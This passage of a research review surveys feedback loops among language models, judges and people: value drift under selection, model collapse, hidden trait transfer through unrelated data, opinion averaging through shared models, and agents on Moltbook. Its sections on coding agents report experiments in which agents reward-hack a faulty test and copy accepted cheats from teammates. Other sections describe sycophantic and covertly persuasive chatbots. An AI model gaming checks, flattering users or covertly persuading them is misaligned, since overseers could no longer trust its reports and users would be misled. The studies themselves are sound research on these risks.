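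They also tested the theory on an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures. When selection favoured images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, aeroplanes dominated within ten rounds. Favouring images the classifier was confident about, whatever their class, also made the classes increasingly unequal. When two thirds of the images in each round were real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

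These results assume a judge with fixed tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the judge's tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without fresh data, any answer with a large enough initial advantage can dominate permanently, but with enough fresh data the outcome no longer depends on the starting point. Fresh data protects less well against sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image generator from people who deliberately selected bad examples.

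### Losing variety without a judge

Tied answers keep their proportions only if the training data is unlimited. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If the next model trains only on that sample, the answer is lost permanently. Repeated sampling therefore destroys variety even when nobody selects among the answers. This loss doesn't systematically favor any answer, because each answer's share stays the same on average from one round to the next. Selection by a judge, in contrast, makes the shares drift in a particular direction.

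According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues first formalised this kind of decay, called model collapse, and demonstrated it in the small language model OPT-125m. In early experiments, researchers discarded all previous data in each round. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) argue in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* that developers instead reuse old data and add new text from the web, as the published records of the Llama, GPT and Phi models suggest.

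Keeping the old data limits how much error builds up over repeated rounds of training. In simple statistical models, replacing all the data in each round makes the variance of the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round's outputs are instead added to all the earlier data, round t adds only 1/t² as much variance as the first, so the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the variance after the first round.

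*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions and with enough samples per round, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the proportion of real data shrinks to zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which collapse still happens very quickly. *Position* (2025), a review of the competing definitions of collapse, considers catastrophic failure unlikely when real data accumulates alongside synthetic data. It still expects models to lose some rare content but gives no clear estimate of how much. This loss matters for opinions because minority positions are rare content.

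### Forecasting a value from spread and agreement

The selection rule requires a reward for every possible answer, and nobody can list them all for a language model. The 2026 post *Value Dynamics* instead uses two measurements from the genetics of breeding. It fine-tunes Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to be risk-seeking or to write insecure code, then puts them through selection loops.

In each round, a model writes six answers per prompt, and a judge compares each one with an alternative. The model then trains on the two answers the judge prefers. The value is then measured again on prompts outside the training set. For gambling, the value is the share of answers that choose the risky option. For code, it is how insecure the model describes its coding habits as being, on a scale from 0 to 1.

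The spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers to a prompt. The agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Both are averages over prompts, and the forecast is

change in value = spread × agreement

With a value of 0.40, a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.5, the next value should be about 0.55. If the six answers to each prompt are identical, the judge has no differences to select on, even if the model takes risks on some prompts and avoids them on others. Selection has no systematic effect on the model's risk-taking if the judge's preferences are unrelated to risk.

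The formula needs no extra factor because, when scores are roughly bell-shaped, the best two of six average about one standard deviation above the mean. If the judge kept only the best of a hundred, the formula would need a factor of about 2.5.

Across 340 rounds, the average value of the kept answers predicted the next measured value with a typical error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The advantage was larger over whole runs, where the rule predicted final values from first-round measurements alone with an error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for no change. Most of the movement happened early, when there was still variety to select from. However, "no change" is a weak baseline for runs in which a judge is shifting the values. Simply predicting that values would reach the end of the scale indicated by the sign of the agreement might also have worked well.

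Two one-off experiments suggest that developers could use the same quantities to steer a loop. In one, adding the original model's answers to a pool that had lost its variety restored the spread, and a value that had been stuck began to move. In the other, replacing the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer set the agreement to −1 and reversed a run that had nearly reached the top of the scale.

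Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement during a run. The correlation depends on which answers the judge is given, and training keeps changing those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, some went up and others went down. A forecast that assumes agreement stays at its initial value can't predict this difference.

A judge that favours typical answers would produce such a split. It favours risk when 55% of the answers are risky and caution when 45% are, so a small chance difference in the first round decides the direction. A judge that prefers moderate risk would instead make cautious models take more risk and reckless ones take less, and the value would settle in between. In either case, a researcher would need to know how agreement depends on the current value, which one early measurement can't show.

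The post covers only short loops, two small models and two values. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses a similar question for reinforcement learning, with a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### An owner and a public who want different things

In many training loops, more than one party selects the outputs that a model trains on. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop with two such parties, a company that owns a model and the public that uses it. In each round, the company selects outputs and trains the model on them. The public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share or upvote, and these join the data for the next round.

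Both parties choose by the same rule as the judge in Ferbach and colleagues' work. The analysis also assumes that training reproduces the selected answers perfectly, that tastes never change, and that the original data shrinks to a negligible share. The outcome depends on whether the two parties share any favourite answers, meaning those with the highest possible reward.

| Favourites of owner and public | What survives |
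|---|---|
| The same | The shared favourites |
| Partly the same | Only the favourites they share |
| Entirely different | The owner's favourites that the public likes best |

Agreement between the two parties therefore doesn't protect variety. When their preferences are identical, the model ends up giving only the answers they both like most. If they share a single favourite, it gives only that answer.

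The first two results are to be expected from repeated selection, but the third, that the owner's preference prevails, is less secure. Suppose answer X scores 1 with the owner and 0 with the public, Y scores the reverse, and Z scores 0.8 with both. Under the theorem, X wins because it is the owner's only favourite. But if both parties chose from large pools and their choices had equal weight, each round would change an answer's odds according to the sum of its two scores. Z would then win, with a total of 1.6 against 1 for X and Y, whoever chose first. The owner's advantage seems to come from the assumption that each new model exactly matches the owner's selection.

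In an experiment with GPT-2, an old and small language model, the owner preferred short sentences, the public preferred sentences of five or six words, and the loop settled at around four. The paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it's unclear whether the loop settled on a compromise or on the owner's preference.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the parties' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can simultaneously preserve what only one side likes, give both sides equal influence, and reach an outcome that doesn't depend on the starting model. This result also depends on the original data fading away. If both parties selected together and enough fresh data entered every round, all three would be possible. The fresh data would keep disputed answers from disappearing, and the loop would have a single end state.

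### Several models in one loop

When several models learn from a shared pool of their outputs, something close to opinion averaging returns. Vu and colleagues analyse developers who each train on their own private data, on public data and on the pool. In the simplest case, a model is a single number, and all datasets are equally informative. If α is the pool's share of the training data, then, apart from sampling errors,

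next model = (1 − α) × what its original data supports + α × average of all current models

This is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with each model's original data in place of an agent's starting opinion. If the original data of three models supports 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and α is 0.5, the models settle around 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. If α is 1, the original data no longer influences the models. They agree after one round, but their shared position then drifts as sampling errors accumulate.

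Vu and colleagues also trained three copies of the small model OPT-350m for fifteen rounds, two on science questions and one on school mathematics. When half of the training data came from the pool, the models gained skills that their own data lacked and became similarly good at one another's tasks. The experiment measured skills instead of preferences and had no judge, so it supports the averaging picture only by analogy.

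Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two models trained on each other's outputs reach a single stable state if each round contains enough real data. In a loop with one model, more selection by its users always brings it closer to their wishes, but with two models it can have a weaker or even opposite effect. Suppose one model's users like brief answers and the other's like detailed ones. If the first model's developer adds more user-selected text, and much of it comes from the second model, the first model may become less brief.

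### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these loops, the preference is visible in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pick up a preference that isn't visible there, and called the effect subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is told that it loves owls, then continues lists of random-looking numbers. Software discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" that starts from the same base model trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the instruction, and afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

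Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. In a simplified version of their argument, the teacher's trait is a small change u to those parameters. The teacher's outputs on any prompt then differ from the student's by about Ju, where the matrix J describes how outputs change with the parameters. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJu. The dot product of that direction with u is |Ju|², which is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and usually moves towards it, even when the prompts are about numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

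The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, linked it to LoRA, a lightweight training method that changes a model's parameters only along a limited number of directions (the number is called the rank). They found the strongest effect at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all parameters. The effect also largely disappeared if the student's standing instructions changed after training. One student chose "wolf" 50% of the time with its training instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% for an untrained model.

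Feng and colleagues overturned the claim about LoRA. They adjusted the learning rate for each rank and found that the effect grew steadily as the rank fell. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student whose parameters were all trained answered "cat" 3% of the time, while a rank-1 student did so 87% of the time. Training all the parameters can pass on the trait too, but it needs far more data. Penalties that keep a student close to its original parameters also strengthened the effect, so some standard precautions against unwanted changes in a model can make this one worse.

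Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must share a base model for preferences to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different models, though it was much weaker. They ran thousands of tests, mostly on versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control.

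| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 2 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 1 point |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 3 points |

Even the small percentages are well above chance, so some transfer can occur without a shared starting point, though strong transfer depends heavily on one. In Pythia, part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo.

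The effect can extend from favourite animals to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6-35B student became better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a teacher with that skill. But a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family reached 9.5% accuracy, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

A judge model can pass on a hidden preference by selecting training data, without writing any of it. Feng and colleagues studied a method that starts with existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps the pairs in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly with a particular instruction than without it. Student models trained on the selected pairs can acquire the preference in the instruction.

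## What happens when a shared model learns from the people it advises?

People can be part of a retraining loop too. Someone asks a language model for advice and writes a post influenced by the answer. Developers then train the next version of the model on posts like it, and that version passes traces of the person's opinion to everyone else who asks.

In the simplest description of this loop, the model is one more participant in repeated averaging. Suppose two people never talk to each other but consult the same model. Each round, developers retrain the model from scratch, taking 75% of the data from the first person and 25% from the second.

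| Participant | Weight on first person | Weight on second person | Weight on model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The influence shares are 0.625 for the first person, 0.208 for the second and 0.167 for the model's own starting opinion. Both people rely on the model equally, but the first has three times the influence of the second, the same ratio as in the training data. If the two people start at 0.8 and 0.2 and the model at 0.5, everyone ends at 0.625. With balanced data, they would end at 0.5.

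If developers retrain the model more slowly, so that it keeps 90% of its previous opinion each round, its starting opinion now makes up 67% of the consensus. The ratio between the two people's shares stays at three to one.

### When people also talk to one another

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add conversation to this picture. Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased estimate of an unknown number. In every later round, people average the opinions of those they listen to and give some weight to the model. The model's next output is

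ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × a weighted average of people's current opinions

A small ρ means fast retraining. The weights in the average represent how much of the training data comes from each person.

The learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and the plain average of everyone's starting estimates, which is the best estimate the group could make. The model improves learning if the gap is smaller with it than without it.

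Most of their results concern a majority and a minority whose members mostly talk within their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large, and two people are ten times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. If the majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, the ideal consensus is 0.67. Without a model, the group settles at 0.78, because each majority member has more connections and so more influence. Their formula gives these results with a model:

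| Weight on the model | Majority's share of training data | Consensus with ρ = 0.1 | With ρ = 0.9 | With ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 67% | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 20% in both groups | 90% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 5% in the majority, 80% in the minority | 67% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The model helps at every speed in the first row, where the data matches the population, and does harm at every speed in the second, where the data overrepresents the majority. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when both groups rely on the model equally, the model always widens the gap if the majority's share of the data is above π²/(π² + 1), where π is the ratio of the group sizes. Here that threshold is 80%, which is also the share of influence the majority would have without a model if the two groups hardly mixed.

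The third row is more surprising because fast retraining leaves the group further from the ideal than having no model, even though the data is representative. The minority largely adopts the model's output, while the majority still listens mostly to itself. The majority's opinions therefore reach the minority through the model, but little of what the minority thinks reaches the majority.

A developer rarely knows how segregated a population is or how much each group relies on the model, so the main theorem concerns whether any fixed mix of training data improves learning across a whole range of conditions. Essentially no mix does if the model is retrained faster than a certain speed, but some mixes do at slower speeds. The conditions include every possible level of reliance in each group and a wide range of segregation, measured as how many times as likely two people are to be connected if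 they belong to the same group. For a majority twice the size of the minority, the proof requires a range of segregation that starts above 4 and extends beyond 40.

Acemoglu and colleagues explain that a fast-updating model keeps absorbing opinions that group conversation has already distorted, and then feeds them back. In their formula, slow retraining helps only by giving more weight to the model's first output, which they assume is an average of people's original estimates, from before anyone had talked. The retraining speed doesn't change people's influence relative to one another once the process is running.

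A language model that starts with a leaning of its own would keep it longer under slow retraining, as the model in the two-person example did. Slow retraining is therefore good advice only if the first version of the model fairly summarizes what people independently knew.

Giving the minority more than half of the training data isn't a reliable fix either. When people rely on the model only a little, this helps at intermediate levels of segregation. If the groups mix well, it overcorrects. If they hardly mix, nearly all influence between them passes through the model, so each group's share of the training data determines the consensus, as it did for the two people who never spoke.

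### One model or several

The same paper compares one global model with local models that each cover a single topic. Only the majority has first-hand information about the first topic, and only the minority about the second. Each local model learns its topic from the informed group, which also relies on that model more than the other group does.

Suppose the right answer is 1 on both topics, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. With the group sizes and connections from the table, conversation alone leads to 0.78 on the first topic and 0.22 on the second. Adding two local models with ρ at 0.9 raises these results to 0.95 and 0.78 when the informed group gives the models a weight of 20% and the other group gives them 10%.

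A global model can't achieve this if it uses the same training weights for both topics. Its two results always add up to 1, as they do without a model, so improving one result worsens the other by the same amount. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local models improve on conversation alone for every topic, and that replacing them with a global model worsens the result for at least one topic.

The comparison seems somewhat unfair to large models, because a developer could give doctors' writing more weight on medicine and engineers' writing more weight on bridges within a single model. The theorem is about matching the data to the topic, which is easier with separate models but doesn't require them.

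Separate models have another advantage if their mistakes are independent. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates groups of 60 people who are each right 70% of the time without help. When everyone sees the same prediction from an AI that is right 85% of the time, the group is also right only 85% of the time. When each person sees an independent prediction instead, the group is right 99% of the time. Copies of one model are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

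### Can a group lock itself into a false belief?

In those models, nobody learns anything new about the world after the start. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a steady supply of new evidence may never correct the group.

In their setup, every user takes a new noisy measurement of an unknown number in each round. Users combine their own evidence with the shared model's belief, and the model combines the beliefs of all its users. Each belief has a confidence that represents the amount of evidence behind it. Users treat the model's belief as independent evidence, although it is partly based on evidence they supplied earlier.

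Let a be the fraction of a user's confidence that the model accepts, and b the fraction of the model's confidence that a user accepts. If each of n users holds one unit of evidence, the model receives na units, and nab units return to each user. The group locks in if

nab > 1

Old evidence then grows each time it passes through the model, while each new measurement enters at its original size. The group becomes increasingly certain of a false value. If nab is 1 or less, the group reaches the true value. For other networks, the same threshold applies to the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of trust weights. The rows of this matrix don't have to sum to one here.

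The condition is easy to meet: with 100 users, it holds as soon as a and b are both above 0.1. In this theorem, though, a "false" belief is any belief that isn't exactly true, so the error can be tiny. If a and b are both 0.12, evidence grows by 44% per trip, and the final estimate is about as accurate as an average of 11 rounds of measurements, or roughly 1,100 measurements in total. Its typical error is only 3% of the error in a single measurement. The group is wrong to be certain, and it would be slow to notice if the true value changed, but its estimate isn't far off. Lock-in becomes much more dangerous when users make the same early mistake.

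The condition also assumes that the model adds up its users' confidence. If the model treated the whole group as no more reliable than one person, *a* would be 1/*n*, and lock-in would require users to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows.

They also simulated the loop in text, using four contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. One hundred agents running on GPT-4.1 nano held opinions on each question. An "authority" running on the same model read all their opinions and sent back a combined statement, and the agents revised their views. On all four questions, opinions ended up clustered near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

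This only weakly supports the theory. On one question, the agents' average rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9, whereas equal-weight averaging would have kept it near 0.5. The model's own leaning could have caused that shift, and Qiu and colleagues don't describe a run with a single agent that would rule this out.

### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and OpenAI's models over roughly a year. They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, arranged the concepts in a tree by similarity, and measured how far apart two random concepts from users' messages typically were. Their main analysis covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

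If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should start falling faster when a model version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three replacement dates in the data. Attributing these bends to the new versions assumes that other influences on diversity change smoothly.

Over the whole period, however, diversity fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. The researchers also followed the heaviest users individually, controlling for time, language and other differences. For these users, all six measures of diversity fell after new versions arrived, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount, and the main measure did not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

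Even a real bend would show only that a new version changed what people wrote about, which could happen without the model having learned anything from its users. For example, a version that is better at one kind of task will attract more conversations about that task. To test the loop, researchers would need versions that differ only in whether developers trained them on recent user data.

The measure also tracks subjects more than opinions. People who argue for and against gun control mention the same concept, so diversity could fall while opinions move apart. Claims that AI makes people think alike have similar problems. *AI may be making us think and write more alike* (Grimmett) describes an opinion paper by University of Southern California researchers, which argues that chatbots are standardising both expression and thought. But in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026)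 found that code submitted to programming contests had become more alike in wording, and found no such change in the approaches behind it.

### Does advice from AI bring people closer together?

Experiments that ask people directly avoid this problem, but they test only half of the loop, the model's influence on people. The strongest evidence of narrowing comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or whether to support a policy. Participants first stated their leaning. Before deciding, they either had no conversation, talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

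Without a conversation, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to grow. The more supportive chatbot left the gap almost unchanged.

Some of this narrowing happened because people were learning, since the ordinary chatbot also made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. But the gap narrowed about as much on subjective questions, which have no right answer to converge on.

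An eight-week field experiment suggests that everyday use has a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for their own purposes. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted the conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

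The chatbot argued against each person's own side, so it pushed opponents and supporters towards each other. Opponents moved by 0.057 and supporters by 0.022, which closed the gap by only about 0.08. The two experiments are compatible, since Conlon and Schwardmann had everyone in the chatbot groups discuss the decision, whereas 40% of the people who got the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect was building up, although it should build up if people keep averaging their opinions with the model's and give the model a small constant weight.

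*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that political positions on Reddit became more polarised after ChatGPT's release, although hostility fell. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The study covers only the first months after the release and compares them with the seasonal pattern of 2021, and its result may mostly reflect early adopters who were already prone to polarisation.

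A chatbot could still fail to bring people together if it gives each of them a different answer. In *AI Pandering*, simulated users with political personas discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with chatbots, which moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. If half of the model's message to each person in the two-person example is that person's own opinion, each person's effective weight on the model falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the gap between them takes 6.6 rounds to halve instead of 3.1. This flattery delays consensus, but the first person still has three times as much influence on the outcome as the second. The two people would keep their original opinions only if the model's message to each consisted entirely of that person's own opinion.

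## Do habits and opinions spread among agents at work and on agent-only social networks?

In most of the experiments so far, agents read one another's writing because a researcher gave them a question to discuss. Agents that write software together read one another's work to do their own, and they can pick up habits from it as well as opinions. Cheating is a convenient habit to study because it leaves traces in the code.

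### One accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models. Reward hacking means passing an automated check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The rules forbade code written just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' latest code. The record usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

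The experiments' total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and almost half of it comes from 2,292 agents in one experiment.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The difference may overstate teammates' influence, because the teammates were live agents working on the same problem. If a problem makes cheating tempting, all the agents working on it will cheat more, whether or not they read the record.

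Vaid therefore also wrote the record in advance and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it, with 78 agents per condition.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

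If agents are randomly chosen to see a cheat, they differ from the rest only by chance in every other way, so a large difference in cheating must come from what they saw. Vaid instead set the conditions directly and balanced the problems across them. With copies of one model, this works almost as well as random assignment because the copies have no past and can't choose their teammates. The experiment doesn't show why the cheat spreads or how often a first cheat would appear in ordinary use.

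Agents may have read the "accepted" label as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A simpler explanation for why copying remained high is that every correct solution failed, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed.

Majority-following can't explain the copying, because in one experiment a single cheat among six teammates' unlabelled submissions led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut that number to 12, and two such messages cut it to 2. Warnings helped much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

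A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record but not the sentence. A shared prompt can therefore give many agents the same habit without any contact between them.

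### How far the habit travels

The habit carried over to new tasks. Vaid cleared the record and gave agents a second problem in the same conversation. Of those whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so clearing the context removed most of the habit.

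To test whether cheating spreads further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent per network cheated in every round. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30% did three rounds after it. When planted honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated after three rounds.

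Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These neighbours were again mostly live agents, so part of the gap could have other causes. Cheating rose over time, so later rounds had both more cheating and more agents with cheating neighbours. Seeing honest teammates fail also leads some agents to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those shown an empty record. Still, a gap this wide is hard to explain without influence, and the results from the prepared records also suggest influence.

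The task matters as well. On a second problem, the networks produced 3,055 submissions and not one cheat.

### A peer assigned at random

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* They formed 420 teams of three agents, using seven models, and gave each agent its own coding task with a faulty test. They randomly assigned a scripted fourth teammate to say it had cheated, say it had reported the problem, or stay silent. When the teammate stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated, compared with 66.2% when it said it had cheated and 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem.

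Four of the seven models had almost no room to change, because the two Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did. GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read the message, because they submitted their code as soon as it passed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was often still undecided when the message arrived, and its cheating rate was 78% with a silent teammate, 98% after the confession and 45% after the honest report. The average over all models therefore understates how far a peer can move an undecided agent. The peer also offered only a sentence about its own task, whereas Vaid's agents saw working code for their own task.

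An opinion spread along with the habit. The confessing teammate claimed that everyone cheats on such tests, and 13.7% of the cheating agents in its teams justified cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. Random assignment does less to prevent bias in this comparison, because it includes only agents that cheated, and the teammate's message also affects which agents cheat. But the cheating rates were so close that this could hardly produce a fourfold difference.

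Ozer and colleagues found no clear spread among the live agents themselves, but only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything in the chat.

Outside such experiments, agents partly choose what they read. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read it may have been the most inclined to cheat in the first place.

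### Did agents on Moltbook grow more alike?

The same difficulty affects all research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with topic communities, comments and votes. Most agents run on software called OpenClaw, which prompts them at intervals to read and post.

Li, Li and Zhou (*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, 2026) analysed 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, from the launch to 8 February. They represented each post as a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The average of these lists soon stopped changing from day to day, but individual posts stayed as varied as before.

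*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents in 42 active communities over a longer period, from 27 January to 6 May. Posts grew more alike in 12 communities and less alike in 8, with no clear trend in the rest. Posts from all 42 communities combined became more varied, and the communities' vocabularies grew less alike.

Opinions in a community can grow more alike without any agent changing its mind. Suppose three members hold opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the first leaves and a newcomer with an opinion of 0.6 joins, the range halves from 0.6 to 0.3 and the average rises from 0.50 to 0.63. The classical models can't produce this, because their groups have fixed members.

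Li, Han and colleagues think this kind of sorting explains their result. In the communities that grew more alike, agents active for at least ten of the eighteen weeks showed no significant convergence. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to those in the community they joined (0.47) than to those in another chosen at random (0.34). Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

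The evidence against gradual adaptation is good, but these data can't distinguish sorting from instant imitation. A newcomer may have read the community's posts before writing its first, and a language model can immediately imitate what is in its context. The newcomer would then fit in from its first post and show no trend afterwards.

### Did individual agents change?

Li, Li and Zhou tested influence more directly. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's own twenty posts before the comment and twenty after. On average, the agent's posts became no more similar to the one it had commented on, and the results looked the same when they used random posts from that day instead. Agents' posts didn't become more like the ones that had earned them upvotes either.

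Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, report the opposite about votes. Their data cover 148,000 agents from 27 January to 28 February. Among the 9,214 agents with a usable profile and enough posts, 71% wrote posts that matched their profile less closely after their most upvoted post than before it. The average similarity between posts and profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

This comparison has no control group, and agents were drifting from their profiles anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, similarity to their profiles fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. A wave of token trading could also have contributed. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 formulaic trading posts, and any agent that joined in after its most popular post would seem to have changed because of the votes. Li, Li and Zhou compared their result with one from randomly shuffled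 votes, so I trust their finding more.

Feng, Huang and colleagues also found that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Agents may pick up hostility from the posts they comment on, but a provocative topic could also draw hostile comments whatever the post's tone.

These measures are all limited evidence about opinions because they mostly track topic and wording, and two agents who disagree about machine consciousness use many of the same words. They also track what agents did after commenting or receiving votes, and receiving a reply may affect an agent differently.

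### Similarity without influence

Agents that run on the same model share its leanings, but Moltbook has no runs of agents in isolation to show how much similarity those leanings produce by themselves. Only 1.5% of profiles list a model, and 89% of those list Claude, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.3 million posts from 27 January to 9 March.

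Their strongest evidence concerns shared prompts. Agents regularly fetch the same instruction file from Moltbook and follow it step by step. On 8 February, the platform limited what new agents could do on their first day, and their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. On 14 February, new instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community. Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, although their share of all posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% because total activity dropped too. An observer who didn't know about the instructions could have mistaken either change for a new norm spreading among the agents.

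Human operators are another common cause. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and topics. Owners can also tell an agent at any time what to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts, using fourteen days of data on 55,932 agents. An agent that runs by itself should post at regular intervals. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% posted regularly and 55% posted so irregularly that Li attributes the pattern to human influence. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

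The 55% figure for human influence is probably too high. Li's measure divides the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean, and counts any result above 1 as human influence. But Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook changed its checking interval from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February. A fully automatic agent that posted at every check, for a week on each schedule, would score 1.24 and be wrongly counted as human-influenced.

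Estimates of the number of operators also conflict. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent for each of 106,916 linked X accounts. The two counts cover different sets of agents. One person can also own several X accounts, so the agents may be less independent than the second count suggests.

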